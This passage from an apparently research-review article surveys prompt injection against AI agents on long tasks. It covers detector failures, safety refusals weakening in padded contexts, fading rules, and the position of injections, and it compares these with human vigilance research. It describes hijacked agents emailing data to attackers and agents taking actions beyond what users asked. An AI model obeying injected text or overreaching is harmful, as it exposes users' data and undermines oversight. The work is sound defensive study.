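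ProtectAI v2 was worse than the judge at distinguishing attacks from clean documents, even though it missed fewer of the same attacks (69.3%) at its original threshold. When Biswas adjusted the threshold to allow false alarms on 1% of the clean documents, it missed 99.3% of the attacks, and no other threshold would have solved the problem. The judge missed attacks because its threshold was badly set.

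Format can cause false alarms even in very short texts. In one of Liu's examples, a banking agent changes a password and the tool returns the two-word message "Password updated." inside labeled brackets. PIGuard gave this the highest possible score, 1.00. When Liu removed only the labels from a larger set of tool outputs, PIGuard's false alarm rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while the share of injections it caught stayed at about 74%.

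Liu attributes such failures to the form of the text in a detector's training data. With a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, the detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections in BIPIA, a test based on emails, tables and code, but 2.1% in AgentDojo's tool outputs. PIGuard's training data included many complete BIPIA inputs but none of AgentDojo's attack templates.

Training PIGuard on an attack did not ensure that it would catch the same attack in a different context. Its training data contained 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu inserted into records from a simulated shop, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the records containing those 53 attacks and 55.8% of the records containing the other nine. A detector trained on short prompts may therefore fail on a long tool output because the format is unfamiliar, and it could fail on a short one for the same reason.

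## Agents on long tasks: suspicious requests, fading rules and late injections

On a long task, an agent receives text in pieces, and by the end its context may hold hundreds of tool outputs along with its own replies. Liu and colleagues left such tasks out of LongPIBench, but they note that injections may behave differently in them, for example by spreading from one step to the next or taking effect later.

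Few experiments follow an injection through a long task. More test whether agents still refuse harmful requests from users when the context is long, or still obey rules they read many turns earlier. These abilities matter for injections too, since an email assistant has to recognise a bad request and remember not to take orders from emails. But noticing the injection in message 41 is a different task, because forwarding a lease is suspicious only when an outsider asks for it, whereas making a fake news video is harmful whoever asks.

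### Harmful requests in a padded context

AgentHarm is a set of harmful tasks for agents, such as making a fake video of two politicians and posting it as real. It comes with simulated tools and with harmless tasks for comparison. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to these tasks. It used the easiest version of each task, which lists the steps and names the first tool, so that agents would not fail just because the task was hard. The table shows the results for increasing numbers of random tokens placed after the task.

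| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to nearly 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell slightly, then jumped near the model's length limit | Fell by 10 percentage points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest test |

It is unclear how far Grok's rate fell. The abstract gives a drop from about 80% to about 10%, but according to the results section the rate halved, which would leave it near 40%.

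The rise in GPT-4.1-nano's refusals does not show that it became better at recognising harm, because its score on harmless tasks also fell by half. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of the refusals were triggered by something other than safety training. A model that has lost track of its task among 200,000 random tokens might reply that it cannot help, and a judge could count that as a refusal. But confusion cannot fully explain the refusals, because with 800,000 tokens of padding GPT-4.1-nano was even less capable, yet it refused less often than at 200,000.

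In long contexts, Grok 4 Fast refused fewer harmful tasks but also completed fewer of them, because it could hardly complete any task. A drop in refusals is more dangerous in a model that can still complete tasks. DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest to this. With up to 50,000 tokens of padding, it refused slightly less often and scored slightly higher on harmful tasks.

The kind of padding also mattered. GPT-4.1-nano scored highest on harmful tasks when the padding was unrelated fiction, followed by encyclopaedia articles on the subject, then random tokens. It scored lowest when the padding was a list of other tasks, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore them. This fits the prediction from attention theory that competing instructions interfere more than ordinary text.

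In both models that Hadeliya and colleagues compared, padding also did more harm after the task than before it. In most real work, the user's request comes first and tool outputs accumulate after it, so placing the padding after the task is also more realistic. The padding itself was less realistic, because it was a single block with no tool outputs or code.

Some refusals were delayed, meaning that the agent made at least one tool call before declining instead of declining as soon as it had read the task. For example, it might research a victim and then decline to send the threatening message. Delayed refusals were a small share of the total, but the share grew with context length, especially in Grok 4 Fast. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that long contexts may weaken early recognition of harm. The first steps of a harmful task can also look innocent, which would delay some refusals whatever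 the context length.

Refusing an injected instruction late can be almost as bad as not refusing at all. If an email assistant opens a lease, copies it into a draft to an outside address and only then objects, it has already completed most of the steps the attacker wanted.

### Relevant text or more text

In *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested models from 2024 or earlier on harmful requests about real documents. Paid workers collected web pages on sensitive subjects and wrote requests about them that might lead a model to answer unsafely. The 1,543 documents averaged 5,424 words.

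All 16 models gave fewer safe answers with the document than without it. GPT-4o's score fell from 73.7% to 40.4%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 74.2% to 13.4%. Part of this gap comes from the scoring. For long inputs, the model had to answer safely twice, once with the request before the document and once with it after, but short inputs required only one safe answer. If GPT-4o had an independent 73.7% chance of answering safely each time, the double requirement alone would lower its score to 54%. The remaining drop is large, particularly for Llama.

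In a separate test that varied length more carefully, Lu and colleagues took 200 documents of more than 8,000 words, ranked their paragraphs by relevance to the sensitive subject, and built shorter versions from the most relevant ones. Safety in the Llama 3.1 models declined steadily as the text grew. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, it dropped sharply with the first 500 words and then barely changed.

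The first 500 words were also the most relevant, so the GPT-4o models may have reacted to the text's topic rather than its length. In another test that supports this, Lu and colleagues replaced the document with random words or an unrelated document of the same length, and the GPT-4o models answered more safely than with the relevant document. The kind of text made much less difference for the Llama models. Length therefore seems to have weakened refusals in the Llama models, but hardly at all in the GPT-4o models once some relevant text was present. Similarly, She and colleagues found that the first added passage changed more of the guard models' verdicts than the next nine did.

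### Harm that a model has to infer

A long context can also contain a harmful aim that no single passage states. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on contexts that stated a harmful aim outright and on contexts where a model had to connect separate pieces of text to work out the aim. Both kinds of context ended with a neutral question.

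When the aim was explicit, models gave safe answers in an average of 100% of cases without padding and 95% with 64,000 tokens of it. When they had to infer the aim, the averages were 55% and 42%, so most of the unsafe answers occurred even without padding, and length added more. The effect of length varied widely between models. On inferred aims, GPT-5.2 lost only a few points, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost nearly 30, and one Qwen model improved. On explicit aims, length had little effect on most models, but Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 100% to 55%.

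To test whether the models had simply failed to find or combine the pieces, Fu and colleagues built harmless versions with the same structure and asked three of the models to work out the aim. GPT-oss-20b succeeded in at least 95% of these cases at every length. The models could evidently combine such pieces in a long text, so the unsafe answers probably reflect a failure to recognise the result as harmful. This evidence is indirect, since success with a harmless aim doesn't prove that a model handled the harmful one the same way. But the explanation matches the failure that Du and colleagues found in maths problems, where a model could recite all the facts and still not use them.

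More reasoning helped, especially in long contexts. Without padding, GPT-oss-120b gave safe answers 72% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting and 92% at its highest. With 64,000 tokens, the figures were 12% and 63%. In a smaller model from the same family, the written reasoning at the low setting mostly showed no sign that the model had recognised the harm. This failure was much rarer at higher settings.

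This makes it more worrying that *Reasoning Shift* found that models, including GPT-oss-120b, wrote less reasoning when the context contained extra material. If the same happens in agents, a long inbox would reduce the reasoning that helps a model recognise a bad request. No experiment has yet tested the two findings together. Injections like message 41 state their aim openly, so they resemble the explicit condition, in which most models did well. An attack spread over several innocent-looking emails would be closer to the other condition.

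### Rules that fade

Developers often defend an agent with a rule, such as never following instructions found in emails. In *MINE*, similar warnings almost stopped working for one model when a single passage grew to about 5,000 tokens. On a long task, many turns of conversation can also separate the rule from the agent's current step.

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested 12 models in a scripted software investigation. On the second turn, the agent read a file containing eight rules about the format of its answers, three on what to include and five on what to leave out. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report, and a program checked which rules the report followed.

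In Gamage's main result, Mistral Large 3 followed a ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but always included a required incident number. Gamage concludes that prohibitions become less effective over a conversation while positive instructions persist. The full results fit that conclusion less neatly. The table shows the share of reports that followed each rule at turns 5 and 25, in runs with no extra text added to the conversation.

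| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Nemotron 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% |
| Begin with a status label | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% |
| End with an audit tag | 100% → 100% | 47% → 33% | 43% → 87% |
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 60% → 10% | 77% → 63% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% |
| No headers | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
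| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 97% |
| No use of "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% |

Only the ban on bullet points decayed badly in more than one model, and the models often broke it even at turn 5. They followed most other bans at or near 100% of the time. Qwen 3.5 failed to follow one positive order more than half the time, while Nemotron got better at following all three positive orders as the conversation went on. A fourth model, Gemma 4 31B, followed every rule at every depth in this version of the test. The results suggest that a rule is most likely to fade when it opposes a strong habit, such as language models' habit of writing lists.

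Gamage also ran a version with 20 extra tool descriptions, about 10,000 tokens in all. At turn 5, these lowered Qwen's compliance with the bullet-point ban from 60% to 10%. The cause may be the content of the descriptions more than their length. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, slightly longer neutral descriptions accounted for 38% of the increase in broken rules, and in Llama 3.3 70B they accounted for none of it. But those increases were small, and this control did not include the models whose compliance with the bullet-point ban decayed.

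A model's own earlier answers may matter as much as distance from the rule. After ten replies that begin with a status label, the context contains ten examples of the correct format. Obeying a ban on bulleted lists leaves no such examples, and if the model writes even one list, it becomes an example of the wrong format. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate this effect from dilution.

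None of the eight rules concerned security. Gamage argues that a ban on bullet points has the same structure as a ban on revealing passwords, but developers train models to protect passwords, not to avoid bullet points. The agent also read the rules in a file during the conversation, whereas a developer would usually put them in the system prompt, which models are trained to favour. The experiment is therefore a reason to test security rules over many turns, but only weak evidence of whether agents would keep following them.

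If prohibitions do fade faster, it might help to tell the email assistant to report any instructions it finds in each message, instead of telling it never to follow them. Each report would remind the assistant of the rule. But the assistant might also start writing "none found" after every email, including message 41, so this approach would need its own test.

### Injections that come late in the task

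In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, attacks seemed to become less effective the later they came. The small model GPT-4o-mini carried out 20 tasks, each designed around three tool calls. The experimenter placed an injection in the output of the first, second, third, fourth or fifth tool, and attack success was 60%, 20%, 10%, 0% and 0%, respectively. A reader could take this to mean that the agent grew more careful as it worked, or that the accumulated text protected it.

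The breakdown of the 20 trials at each position gives a different explanation.

| Tool output with the injection | Obeyed | Reached it but did not obey | Finished before reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 19 |

When the injection was at the second position or later, the attack failed in 74 trials, and in 61 of them the agent had finished before it reached the injection. In one task, the user asks which meetings are on this week's calendar. When the calendar contained the injection, the agent emailed the schedule to the attacker. When the injection was in the contact list, the agent read the calendar, answered the question and stopped without opening the contact list, so it had no chance to notice the injection. No task needed more than three calls, so the agent reached the fourth and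 fifth positions only when it made extra calls.

Among trials in which the agent reached the injection, it obeyed in 12 of 18 at the first position, 4 of 7 at the second, 2 of 7 at the third and none of 5 after that. These shares also fall, but they are poor evidence of growing vigilance because the numbers are tiny and the agent kept working that far only on certain tasks, so the sample is skewed. The position labels are also unreliable, since one of the two injections that succeeded at the "third" position did so because the agent called that tool first.

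Claude Haiku 4.5 never obeyed an injection in the same tests. With the injection in the first tool output, it answered 9 of the 20 requests without calling any tool, so only the other 11 are evidence of resistance. Cleaning only the first tool output would have stopped 67% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini, according to the paper. That figure depends on how short the tasks were, and cleaning only the first output would be risky for an agent that has to read all sixty messages.

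Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only injections that the agent had read. In their test of reading order, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 6.8% of the time when the agent read the poisoned source first, and 3.5%, 5.4% and 4.9% when it read that source second, third and fourth. The margins of error overlap, so the results show no sign of a trend, but a task with four sources is short by current standards.

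The overall size of the job had a clearer effect. In coding work, GPT-5.4 obeyed 23.8% of the injections it read when the user set a single task, 12.2% when the job combined two or three tasks, and 10.7% with four or five. These rates count only injections the agent had read, so early finishing cannot explain the drop. Larger jobs also give the agent more legitimate instructions, which may compete with the injected one. The three groups contained different work, however, so the single tasks may have been easier to attack for other reasons. Guo and colleagues separated silent failures from open refusals only in a different set of tasks, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.4 noticed more injections in large jobs or just failed to follow them while handling the user's other instructions.

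### Results for current agents

Newer agents rarely fall for a familiar attack, even on tasks with many steps. Guo and colleagues gave eight models the same injection, disguised as an important message from the user, and again counted only cases in which the agent had read it.

| Model | Coding | Office work | Other tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
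| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 14.4% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.0% | 21.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 65.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4o | – | – | 43.6% |

The difference between models is far larger than any effect of length or position that Guo and colleagues measured. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed about two thirds of the injections it read in coding and office work, while three other recent models obeyed almost none. Long tasks evidently don't make every agent vulnerable to injections. But the attack always used the same wording, of a well-known type that some developers may have trained their models to resist.

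Human attackers adapt their wording. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants saw the agent's transcript before writing an attack and could retry as often as they liked. Even against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, they found at least one working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios. For every model, successful attacks kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate.

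Across all models, attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents using tools such as email or shopping services, 3.1% on agents operating a computer screen and 2.5% on coding agents. The coding scenarios began with transcripts from real coding sessions, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that models resisted these attacks better because the transcripts resembled their safety training. This is another sign that padding and simulated text can give misleading results.

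Gray Swan, which runs the competition, held further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Anthropic reports in its June 2026 system card that Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan. In other tests of attacks on agents, Claude Mythos 5 was broadly comparable to Anthropic's earlier models.

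Repeated attempts can also make an attack much more likely to succeed, according to VentureBeat's account of the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the agent operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Added safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

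The reported breakdowns do not show how attack success changes with context length. The competition's main results are broken down by model, setting and attack strategy, and those in Anthropic's card, according to VentureBeat, by type of environment, number of attempts and safeguards. Even breaking down the competition's results by length would not cover injections the agent had read much earlier, because the competition always placed them in the last part of the transcript.

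The figures for repeated attempts do point to a danger of long tasks that is unrelated to fading attention, which is that an agent that reads more pages from strangers gives attackers more chances. Suppose an agent obeys 0.5% of the injections it reads, independently and regardless of context length. The chance that it obeys at least one is about 5% after 10 injections and about 39% after 100. Real attempts are not independent, as the Opus 4.6 figures show, because 200 independent attempts with a 17.8% success rate would almost never all fail. A study would find this agent much less safe on long tasks if it counted hijacked tasks, but would find no change if it measured the share of injections obeyed.

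## Human vigilance research and how far it applies to models

Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied people who watch for rare signals. Their findings apply directly to the people who approve an agent's actions or check its work, who often have the last chance to stop an attack. The findings may also help predict when a model will miss an injection, but only where the cause of human misses has a counterpart in the model. Tiredness is the most familiar cause in people, and models have no counterpart to it.

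### The clock test

The Royal Air Force suspected that people on long watches became worse at spotting signals, and it asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study this. He built a clock-like device with a pointer that moved in single steps and occasionally jumped two. His subjects watched it for two hours and reported the double steps. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Psychologists now call this decline the vigilance decrement. Mackworth published the first results in 1948.

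Researchers still disagree about what declines during a long watch. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes two papers from 1963 that applied signal detection theory to the problem and reached opposite conclusions. Broadbent and Gregory found that observers adopted a stricter criterion as the watch went on, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that observers lost sensitivity. Mackworth and Taylor's observers had to respond about every five seconds, and Broadbent and Gregory's responded about once a minute or less often.

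In the late 1970s, Parasuraman proposed that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the observer has to compare each one with a remembered standard. This would apply to listening for a tone slightly louder than usual, but not to listening for a tone inside a burst of noise, because each burst contains everything the listener needs. See and colleagues combined 42 studies in 1995 and found that sensitivity fell in most of the 138 conditions, including many that Parasuraman's rule would exclude. The average effect size was 0.71.

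### Lost sensitivity or a stricter criterion

Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that many of these losses of sensitivity could be measurement errors. A stricter criterion should reduce both hits and false alarms, but observers in vigilance tests raise very few false alarms to begin with, and the number cannot fall below zero. *Beyond detection rate* explains that this makes a stricter criterion hard to distinguish from a loss of sensitivity.

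Suppose an observer has a constant d′ of 4 and judges 500 non-targets in each half of a watch. In the first half, the observer catches 80% of the targets and has a false alarm rate of 0.08%. In the second half, a stricter criterion lowers these rates to 60% and 0.009%. The most likely number of false alarms in each half is zero. Because d′ can't be calculated from a false alarm rate of zero, a researcher would have to substitute the same small rate in both halves, and d′ would appear to fall by about 0.6.

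Tests of injection detectors can have this problem too. PIShield raised no false alarms in LongPIBench. If it missed more injections in longer texts, the error rates alone could not show whether it had lost sensitivity, although its scores might.

Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals. To get more false alarms, they gave one group some lures, which were words for other animals. Sensitivity seemed to fall over time when the researchers counted responses to all non-targets together, but it held steady when they compared targets only with lures. The criterion still became stricter in that comparison. Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) replied in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings* that Thomson and colleagues had misinterpreted earlier research and misapplied it to their own experiment. Klein and Feltmate agree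 that the 2016 paper by Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the literature.

Newer studies help to separate the causes by measuring how detection changes with signal strength. In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, 99 young adults showed a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses, which are moments when the observer isn't attending to the task. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* tested 356 people at a forced pace of 40 trials a minute, chosen to encourage a loss of sensitivity. It found a stricter criterion and more lapses, but decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. A reanalysis of an earlier study traced its apparent loss of sensitivity to a badly specified model. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, also found no change in sensitivity.

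The recent evidence therefore suggests that people miss more signals over time because they adopt a stricter criterion for reporting them and have more lapses of attention. Klein and Feltmate still think it would be wrong to rule out a loss of sensitivity in every kind of vigilance task.

### Overload or wandering minds

The older explanation for declining vigilance was boredom, since watching a dial seems to demand very little. However, Grier et al. (2003) point to studies in which observers rated vigilance tasks as mentally demanding. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) developed this into a theory that sustained watching uses up a limited supply of mental resources. Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2015) instead proposed that the supply stays constant but more of it goes to unrelated thoughts over time.

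How much people have to monitor can affect their vigilance, as well as how long they monitor it. In a two-hour air traffic control simulation, 48 men monitored 4, 8 or 16 targets on a display. Only the men with 16 targets became slower to detect signals as the session went on. This lends some support to the idea that load and time combine, but the study measured people's reaction times, and models have no equivalent of slowing down over a two-hour session.

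### Rare targets

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even in short tasks. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed it in 2005 with simulated baggage screening. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of searches with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

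Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes an experiment in which volunteers searched bags for guns and knives. They missed about 20% of the weapons when there were 20 in 40 bags, and about 40% when there were 20 in 1,000 bags. Adding bags without weapons resembles adding harmless messages to an inbox. But each bag was a separate search, so the experiment provides little evidence about a single document that grows longer.

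How often each kind of target appears also matters. Players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer who sees crude injections every day could still miss an unusual one.

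One cause of the effect is that people stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything. Another is habit, since someone who has pressed "no target" a hundred times may press it again before thinking. In one experiment, people caught many of these mistakes when they could correct their last answer.

A stricter criterion can also be a sensible response to rarity. If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, and a share p of the texts contain a target, the best criterion is

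c = ln((1 − p) / p) / d′

With d′ = 2 and targets in half the texts, the best criterion c is 0 and the observer catches 84% of the targets. With targets in 1% of the texts, the best c is 2.3 and the observer catches only about 10%. In security, a miss usually does much more harm than a false alarm. If it does 99 times as much harm, the best c at 1% returns to 0. An observer who has adapted only to how rare targets are will therefore be too reluctant to raise an alarm.

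### Rare malicious emails

In 2018, Sawyer and Hancock tested the low-prevalence effect in simulated office work. Participants handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks, and attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. However, each participant in the 1% group received only three attacks.

A later attempt to replicate the effect failed. Wei (2023), in *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, used real emails and a larger set, of which 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% were phishing. Sensitivity, criterion and miss rates did not differ significantly between the groups. The thesis does not rule out a modest effect, but it makes the earlier result less certain.

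Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, tested the rarity of phishing emails and the number of emails separately and then together. Rarity could lower people's sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell phishing from legitimate emails, and a stricter criterion for calling an email phishing would not explain that. Having many emails to review made the task seem harder in one experiment, and in another it made people less accurate when half of the emails were phishing. But accuracy was close to chance in all three experiments. A reviewer can miss a malicious email because it is hard to recognise, even when such emails are common and the inbox is small.

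### Gorillas in lung scans

People can also overlook something obvious because they are looking for something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In 2013, Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous, and added a picture of a gorilla to one set of scans. Most did not notice it. Unlike the targets in a clock test or a baggage search, the gorilla was not what they had been asked to find.

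*Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, found five papers on the effect in radiology. Some of the unexpected objects were medically important, such as a large breast mass, so the effect isn't limited to things a specialist could safely ignore. The review also describes a related effect, in which noticing one abnormality makes a radiologist less likely to notice another. If agents behave the same way, an attacker could use a crude injection to draw attention away from a subtle one.

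An injection in an inbox is more like the gorilla than Mackworth's double step, because a user who asks for a summary has not asked for a security check. Researchers could adapt the design of *Don't blink* (Kates, Perche and colleagues, 2021) for agents with few changes. In that study, physicians interpreted four written radiology reports, one of which contained either an examination finding in the wrong place or a quotation from *Doctor Who*. Researchers could put either a subtly inappropriate request or an obviously out-of-place one in a set of emails, ask an agent for a summary, and record whether it mentions the request.

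### Tests of remedies

Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call in the middle of the watch, or feedback on performance reduced or stopped the decline. Telling people to be especially attentive had no effect.

The low-prevalence effect has been harder to remove. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list methods that did not eliminate it, including forcing people to wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they had not looked at. Results for having two people search are mixed. Telling people to pick the item that most resembled a target, whether or not a target was there, did eliminate the effect, but this produces something like a false alarm in every clean image. When researchers added a second step that asked whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect came back.

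Inserting known targets works better. Many countries require a version of this in airports, where software projects a fictitious gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag and notifies the screener afterwards. Airports use it mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance. Becker and colleagues tested whether inserted targets also help people find real ones.

In the first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. Each student did 250 real searches, 10% of which contained a T, with and without 50 extra searches that gave feedback. Students found more of the real targets when they had the extra searches. False alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition, so the students had not simply become more willing to say yes. By contrast, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in earlier work by Wolfe and colleagues, bursts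 of frequent targets increased false alarms as well as hits.

In later experiments by Becker and colleagues, when people had to look for both T and O, inserted targets helped mainly with the letter they matched. Eye tracking suggested that the insertions guided people towards items with similar features, without making them inspect more items. Test injections planted to keep reviewers alert would therefore need to resemble the attacks reviewers are likely to face, and might do little to help them notice a new kind of attack.

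The number of insertions needed is also a practical problem. Scattering 50 known targets among the 250 real searches raised the share of targets from 10% to 25%. An inbox with one real injection in 1,000 emails would need about 330 fake ones to reach the same share. Smaller numbers may still help, but inserted targets don't always beat the alternatives. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

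### Which causes a model could share

A language model has no energy supply to deplete. Its weights stay fixed while it works, so an agent that has completed 50 steps and a new copy given the same transcript will behave the same, apart from random variation. In animals, the decline in vigilance seems to have a physical basis. Klein and Feltmate describe experiments in which stimulants reversed it in rats and caffeine reduced it in jumping spiders.

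If an agent gets worse during a long task, the cause has to be something in its context, such as a diluted warning or the example of its own earlier replies. A break would not help. A fresh context might, but it could also remove the information that shows why a request is suspicious. GPT-5.4 showed no clear sign of such a decline in the test of reading order by Guo and colleagues.

Models have a counterpart to human lapses of attention, although the cause is different. Suppose a detector catches 80% of injections and flags 10% of clean texts, but software cuts a quarter of the texts so short that nothing is left to flag. The detector will then catch 60% of injections and flag 7.5% of clean texts. Its measured sensitivity (d′) falls from 2.12 to 1.69 and its criterion (c) rises from 0.22 to 0.59, although it performs as well as before on the text it receives. A human observer with the same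 initial rates who looked away for a quarter of the watch would produce the same numbers.

A long input can also reduce how much a model reasons, as *Reasoning Shift* found with maths problems. This is a little like a person who stops searching early, except that the model still processes every token that reaches it before it answers and only cuts short its reasoning about the text. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the low-prevalence effect occurs in a different setting from the vigilance decrement. Signals in vigilance experiments appear only briefly, while a medical image stays in view until the expert moves on. An email in an agent's context also stays available, so baggage screening is a better comparison than radar.

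Rarity could affect a model through its training. If nearly all the emails in a detector's training data are clean, it can learn the same reluctance to flag emails that follows from the formula above, and apply it to every email it reads. It also has fewer examples of rare kinds of attack to learn from. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) found a similar pattern in diagnosis, where language models were about two to six times less accurate on ultra-rare diseases than on less rare ones, with every disease counted equally. But rare diseases also appear less often in training text, and the experiment could not fully separate the two explanations.

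The rarity of attacks within the context could also affect detection, depending on how the software presents the texts. If a detector reads each email in a separate call, it has no record of the previous 999, so their harmlessness cannot make it less likely to flag an attack. A detector that reads them all in one context could miss an attack because it infers that attacks are rare or copies the "clean" verdicts it has already written.

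Direct tests of this are hard to find. A good test would mix the same injected emails with different numbers of clean ones and show them to a model both in a single context and in separate calls. Keeping the total length constant would separate the effect of rarity from the effect of dilution.

Studies of language models as judges show that context can move the criterion. *UDHRBench* (2026) tested how well models recognise answers that violate human rights. For the judge Fanar, misses outnumbered false alarms by about 14 to 1 with one prompt and 20 to 1 with another, but by only 5 to 1 when the prompt included examples. ChatGPT made more false alarms than misses throughout. The experiment did not vary how common violations were, so it does not show whether rarity shifts the balance of errors.

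A second experiment more closely resembles warning a model about manipulation. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), models checked whether documents were current, using a record that was sometimes incomplete. Relying on the record made them miss problems. When the prompt gave the record less authority or warned that it was incomplete, Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught most or all of the problems the record had made them miss, and Claude caught seven of eight. But false alarms on decoys also returned to about their earlier level. The warning changed which evidence these judges relied on but did not help them weigh both sources case by case.

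Other judges may hardly respond to context. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that most safety judges kept most of their verdicts when they received new information, and changed them more often for texts with unusual words. A judge's verdict on an unfamiliar injection may therefore depend more on the surrounding text than its verdict on a familiar one.

Dilution in models is a plausible counterpart to load in people, but the comparison with human mental resources is loose. A model does more computation when it is given more text, whereas a person with more emails to read in the same time can put less effort into each. The experiments on text length are much better evidence about models than any theory of human mental resources.

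Inattentional blindness has the most obvious counterpart in models, but the gorilla image that most radiologists missed in lung scans contained no instruction. A person who fails to notice an instruction cannot follow it, whereas a model can follow an injected command without identifying it as suspicious. A task that absorbs an agent's attention could make it less likely to flag the command, less likely to follow it, or both. The human experiments measure only whether people notice the unexpected object.

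### People who approve an agent's actions

Many agents ask their user for permission before they send a message, spend money or delete a file. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well this protects people who don't work in software. The 113 participants supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action, a second relied on a model's review, and a third set rules in advance that allowed, banned or required approval for each type of action.

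People who judged every action let through about 40% of the excessive ones, compared with about 46% with the model's review and about 60% with the participants' own rules. Participants in the own-rules group had mostly chosen rules that required their approval, and they approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through.

Fatigue is an unlikely explanation after only 18 decisions, and excessive actions were not rare, at seven in 18. The group with rules also faced fewer requests for approval, about 11 instead of 18, yet it let more excessive actions through. Fewer prompts are evidently not enough to make people reject the bad ones. The agent in this study overreached without an attacker, so an injection could be easier or harder to catch.

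Real users often face many more requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the action was approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases the prompt did not give the user enough information. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in the file.

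Researchers use the term "approval fatigue" for the loss of care that follows many approval requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that people tend to accept a system's suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong, and agree more readily when they see a suggestion before forming their own view. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Software that treats ten quick approvals as a sign of trust could therefore mistake fatigue for trust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes oversight of individual actions as already under strain, and cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers.

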